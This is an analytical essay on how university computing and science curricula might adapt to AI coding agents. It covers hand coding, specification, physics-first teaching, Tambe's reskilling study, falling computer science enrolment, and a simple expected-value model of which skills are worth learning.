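In April 2026, a panel at Oregon State University debated whether students should start with specification, architecture and verification, and learn low-level programming later. Some panelists supported the change. Others warned that students who don't know what the abstractions stand for won't be able to debug a generated system that fails. In *You Can't Open an LLM With a Screwdriver*, an analysis of the discussion, Feng, Damevski and colleagues (2026) distinguish access to software, the ability to produce it, from control, the ability to inspect, repair and maintain it. They think AI spreads access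 much more widely than control. They leave open how much grounding a supervisor needs, and don't claim that the panel represents the profession.

*Now's the Time* (2026), a proposal for reforming the degree, is more specific. It recommends, for example, that graduates know when a program uses a hash table and how that affects performance. A hash table uses an employee's number to calculate where the record is stored, so a lookup takes about one step however many employees there are. With a plain list, the program searches from the top. If an agent writes a payroll program that searches a list once for every timesheet, a test with 50 employees takes about 1,250 steps, too few for anyone to notice a delay, but a run with 200,000 employees takes about 20 billion. Someone who knows the difference can ask which method the program uses before the firm relies on it.

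An agent can also run the large test itself. *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (Akbar, Challen and colleagues, 2026) describes a discussion of this at an online workshop for computing teachers in July. One participant argued that even experts who no longer write code sometimes have to insist on one software library over another, which takes deep knowledge of both. Someone replied that current models can fetch both libraries, compare their speed and decide within minutes. Another participant had designed a course on reading code, expecting students to read far more than they wrote. Six months later, after a week in which one model wrote code, a second reviewed it and the first corrected it, that teacher no longer thought students would need the skill.

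A better argument for learning to read code is that code is precise while English is ambiguous, so a person who can't read the code can't check directly which meaning of an instruction the model chose. This holds however good models become, though tests can reveal many wrong interpretations without anybody reading code, as when someone checks sample payslips from a payroll program.

The same reasoning favours teaching specification. *Reshaping Undergraduate Computer Science Education in the Generative AI Era* (2026), a white paper from workshops organised by the National University of Singapore and Google, calls the ability to specify and verify behaviour "arguably the most durable technical skill" a graduate can have. Universities have usually taught formal verification as an advanced or optional subject. But the hardest specification mistakes to avoid are misunderstandings of what a particular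 customer wants, which a logic course doesn't cover. The workshop participants chose to attend, and the white paper acknowledges that their proposals are untested.

### Physics first, with a little programming

Larry Engelhardt, a physicist at Francis Marion University in South Carolina, thinks students should give priority to their own field. In *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (2026), he wants them to know physics well enough to do it themselves, and computing well enough to discuss it and direct an AI agent.

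Engelhardt's reason is that people can safely delegate only work they can validate. Scientists trust a standard library routine without reading its code because millions of people have used it, and somebody would have noticed a systematic error. An agent's simulation may have only one user, and the plot of a wrong trajectory looks as smooth as that of a correct one.

Students are advised to predict the sign and rough size of an answer before the agent runs anything. To check a simulated ball with air resistance, they can turn the resistance off and compare the result with the known formula, then halve the time step and see whether the answer changes much. These checks use physics and mathematics and don't require software engineering. Engelhardt ranks asking the same agent again as the weakest check.

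Engelhardt still has students write a fifteen-line program themselves, using Euler's method, which assumes that the current rate of change lasts for a whole step. They must then reproduce it in a quiz without AI. For a quantity that starts at 1 and always shrinks at a rate equal to its own size, steps of 0.5 give 1, 0.5, 0.25, which is a little low but heads towards zero as it should. Steps of 3 give 1, −2, 4, −8, which changes sign and grows at each step. A student who has seen this knows why to vary the step size in a simulation written by an AI agent.

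Engelhardt calls it an untested assumption that such a short period of coding is enough, and writes that the field has no controlled studies of students learning computational physics through agents. The plan also suits physics better than most fields, because a physics degree already includes a lot of mathematics. A payroll specialist can check that an employee without overtime is paid hours times rate, but learning payroll doesn't teach why a numerical method becomes unstable.

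### Two semesters without AI

At Brigham Young University–Idaho, computer science students do all their own coding for two semesters before AI enters their courses. In BYU-Idaho's *Why Computer Science Students Spend Two Semesters Learning to Code* (2026), department chair Nathan Jack gives the reasons. In class, students get printed code and explain in pencil what it does. Later they must use AI, and they finish projects in a few weeks that would otherwise take a semester. Jack and other faculty asked employers, from Apple and Intel to small start-ups, what they wanted. The employers said AI magnifies what people bring to it, so a weak programmer with AI can create bigger problems.

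Jack adds that job interviews include the same kind of question as the pencil exercises. That is a good reason for a student graduating next year to do the exercises, but whether it will still be one in 2030 depends on what interviewers ask then. Schmidt and Runfola (2025), in *Liberating Logic in the Age of AI*, also think everyone should still learn to code "for now", though they would shift the emphasis from writing programs by hand to defining problems and verifying solutions.

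The experimental support comes from studies in which AI users learned less, such as the Trio trial with 52 developers. The Singapore white paper cites a larger study by Bastani and colleagues with nearly 1,000 students. Students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 scored 48 percent higher in practice but 17 percent lower on the exam, which they took without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers reduced the harm.

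This evidence suggests that beginners shouldn't be given the answers, but it doesn't show that they should be banned from using AI for a year. However, a tutor that withholds answers only works if students use it. Engelhardt built one for a class of about fifteen in autumn 2025. It was excellent for students who were willing to engage and useless for the others, who could easily switch to an unrestricted model.

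Hand coding is mostly a way to learn something else, so its value depends on the value of what it teaches. In the Zurich experiment, students who knew more computer science tended to build better apps, even though they never saw the code. Teachers learned the foundations before AI coding tools existed, as participants in the July workshop noted, so they can't easily judge from their own careers how much hand coding it takes to acquire such knowledge.

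### Learning the jobs next to your own

Andrew Ng, the computer scientist who founded the online education company DeepLearning.AI, recommends developing a broad range of skills. In *AI Rewards Generalists Who Can Build New Skills*, he argues that cheaper coding raises demand for the work around it, such as choosing an architecture and deciding what a product should do. He sees specialised developers becoming "full-stack" developers, who handle every layer of a program, and expects similar changes in other fields. Some companies, for instance, have separate people to find job candidates, schedule interviews and run the hiring process. When AI finds candidates and does part of the scheduling, one recruiter can do all three jobs.

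Ng suggests that people ask which tasks their teammates would have done in 2022 and learn to do those with AI. His advice fits the small experiment at IG, where AI closed the gap more fully for people in a related job than for technologists. Ng makes an exception for careers that reward depth, such as that of a doctor who specialises in one condition, where he thinks the outcome depends on how quickly AI advances in the specialty.

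Ng expects breadth to bring higher pay. But if one recruiter can do the work of three, a firm needs three times as much hiring to keep all its recruiters employed, and skills that AI makes easy to learn won't be scarce for long. The ability to combine many strands of work into one result may stay scarce, but Ng associates it with seniority, and few students can acquire it during a degree.

### Algorithms for accountants or accounting for programmers

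Prasanna Tambe, an economist at the Wharton School, has studied what happens when people who know a field also learn technical skills. *Management Science* published the research as *Reskilling the Workforce for AI*, but the details here come from a manuscript of the paper titled *Workforce Reskilling for AI* (Tambe, 2025).

Tambe first analyzed about 61 million US job advertisements from January 2014 to June 2016. By 2016, only a third of the advertisements asking for algorithmic skills were for IT jobs. The others were especially likely to ask for considerable domain expertise.

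A second dataset contained the skills that workers at large public firms listed in online profiles. Tambe took occupations that need a lot of domain knowledge and decision-making, in areas such as finance, law and health care, and calculated the share of their workers with algorithmic skills. Call this share φ (phi), measured in standard deviations from the average firm. Tambe estimated each firm's investment in algorithms, A, from the algorithmic skills of its IT staff. Then, for 7,198 firm-years (one firm in one year) from 2015 to 2021, Tambe fitted an equation of the form

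log(market value) = a × log(A) + b × φ + d × φ × log(A) + other factors.

Tambe found that investors valued the same investment in algorithms 15 percent more for each standard deviation increase in a measure of algorithmic skills among the firm's domain experts. Investments in data management and networks showed no such pattern.

The 15 percent comes from comparing different firms in the same industry. When Tambe compared each firm only with itself over time, the effect disappeared. Tambe suggests that seven years is a short period because firms take a long time to build these skills. Alternatively, successful firms may attract skilled accountants and invest in algorithms without either causing the other. The data end before ChatGPT's release.

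Tambe's results favour teaching algorithmic skills to accountants over keeping those skills in the IT department. They don't show whether teaching accounting to programmers would work as well, because Tambe didn't measure domain knowledge among IT staff. "Algorithmic skills" here means the ability to use tools such as machine learning and predictive software, which a worker could have without knowing why a sorting algorithm is fast. The study therefore provides little evidence about the value of theory as universities teach it.

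A higher company valuation also does not mean higher wages for the accountants. Highly valued firms had a clear lead in φ early in the period, but the others had caught up by the end, which Tambe attributes partly to a growing supply of such workers. No-code tools also spread faster among domain experts. In an article from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, Tambe says that "AI is becoming like Excel". Most office jobs require Excel, so few people earn a premium for knowing it.

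### What universities have changed

Some courses now assume that students use AI agents. Akbar and colleagues describe an advanced programming course in which students built part of a commercial system that had taken about a hundred programmers roughly a year. The instructor deliberately assigned more work than students could finish, and spent ten minutes of each class negotiating what to cut. The instructor concluded that the course had really taught students to break a problem into parts. In a requirements course, students wrote specifications and had agents implement them.

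Assessment has changed as well, because a finished program no longer shows what a student can do. Engelhardt uses quizzes without AI and oral exams in which students defend AI-assisted code after software has removed its comments. In a systems programming course with 700 students, the instructor graded a written explanation and a short video instead of the code. More students then failed the in-person tests than before, and the instructor thought they had "deluded themselves into thinking they were learning." Oral exams give better evidence, but they take more time as the number of students grows. One organiser of the July workshop estimated that an assignment AI can't do stays that way for about a semester, while revising a curriculum takes years.

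Universities are also mixing AI with other subjects. According to ABC News' *AI boom means everyone wants to dabble in computer science* (2026), Purdue now has an AI requirement for graduation, and Ohio State requires AI fluency. Northwestern is adding an AI major and making it easier for students from other departments to take its AI courses. BYU-Idaho is developing a degree that combines business, technology and AI. Most of these changes teach some computing to students in other fields rather than teaching programmers another field, which is the direction Tambe's results support.

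Fewer US students are choosing computer science this autumn than a year earlier, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026).

| Programme | Change in enrolment, autumn 2025 to autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Computing, four-year colleges | −12.4% |
| Computing, two-year colleges | −12.3% |
| Computing, graduate | −10.4% |
| Health, four-year colleges | +6.2% |
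| All undergraduates | +0.6% |

Students who do choose computer science are also more likely to leave than those in other large fields. According to the National Student Clearinghouse's *Computer Science Enrollment Is Cooling* (2026), 85.0 percent of computer science students who started a bachelor's degree in autumn 2024 were still enrolled a year later, the lowest share among the ten largest fields. The share in engineering was 93.1 percent.

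The number of graduates hasn't fallen yet. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, which covers university computing departments, counted a record 32,266 bachelor's degrees in computer science, but 12.9 percent fewer new students in the subject. Across all the computing majors surveyed, which also include computer engineering and information, the number of new students rose 1.2 percent. Some students may therefore have moved to a related degree, though the two figures may not cover the same departments.

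This matters for the sixth premise, that few people can acquire the knowledge quickly. Schmidt and Runfola recall that students rushed into computer science in the early 1980s and again in the late 1990s, and left both times when the prospects disappointed them. A student who enters while others are leaving will compete with fewer people of the same age. But if degrees in the surveyed departments fell by 12.9 percent, those departments would produce only about 4,200 fewer graduates a year, in a country with 2.5 million software developers. Even if the national drop were several times larger, it would take many years to make experienced people scarce.

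### Bets with different lifetimes

No trial can yet compare the earnings or skills of graduates of these curricula, because a student who started a redesigned four-year degree in 2025 won't finish until 2029. Someone who began in autumn 2026 will graduate in 2030. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every seven months, which is METR's original and slower estimate, it would grow from a working week to more than two working years by then.

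A skill with a short life is therefore a much worse bet for a new student than for someone already working. Suppose that in each year there is a chance h that models catch up with people at some skill, after which employers stop paying extra for it. If learning the skill takes n years, the expected number of years of extra pay is

(1 − h)ⁿ / h,

ignoring retirement.

| Chance each year that models catch up | Skill learned in one year | Skill that takes a four-year degree |
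|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.0 years of extra pay | 6.6 |
| 30% | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 0.1 |

Brethorst's advice can thus be sound for experienced engineers even where it is not for an eighteen-year-old. At 30 percent, an engineer who learns a field in a year still gets more than two years of extra pay from it, while a student who spends a degree on it gets less than one year.

Nobody knows h for theory or for domain work, so it also helps to work out what each plan is worth in each possible case. Suppose full training in either one earns an extra $10,000 a year until models overtake people at it, and half the training earns 70 percent of that. Half the training might earn that much if most of the benefit comes from reaching a working knowledge, as most of the gain in success did in Anthropic's records of coding sessions.

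| Models overtake people at | Theory only | Domain only | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $10,000 | $10,000 | $14,000 |
| Theory | $0 | $10,000 | $7,000 |
| Domain work | $10,000 | $0 | $7,000 |
| Both | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If each skill has an even chance of keeping its value, the combined plan earns $7,000 on average, compared with $5,000 for either specialised plan. But if employers pay mainly for mastery, so that half the training earns only 30 percent of the full premium, the combined plan averages $3,000 and specialising is better. Choosing a combined degree therefore assumes that a working knowledge of two skills is worth more than mastery of one.

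The fundamentals-first plan belongs mostly in the theory column, as does hand coding, which mainly serves to teach theory. Models already solve well-defined theoretical problems for a few dollars, so a student who takes this route is relying on the parts of theory that exams test least, such as seeing which problem a firm has and understanding a system well enough to be accountable for it. Engelhardt's plan belongs mostly in the domain column, but it includes enough mathematics to offer some of the benefits of theory. A student who follows it also needs to choose a field where, unlike in payments, most of the knowledge isn't public. Ng's advice relies more on being able to move between the columns than on any one of them, and it would lose the most value if models overtook people at everything.

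Students can put off some decisions about what to study. If models have a 30 percent chance each year of catching up with a given skill, the chance that they will have done so by the start of the fourth year is about two in three. A student who leaves the subject most likely to lose its value until then can see whether it is still worth learning, and skip it if it isn't. Waiting is easier with a programming tool than with mathematics, where later courses build on earlier ones, or with a field that takes years of practice to learn.
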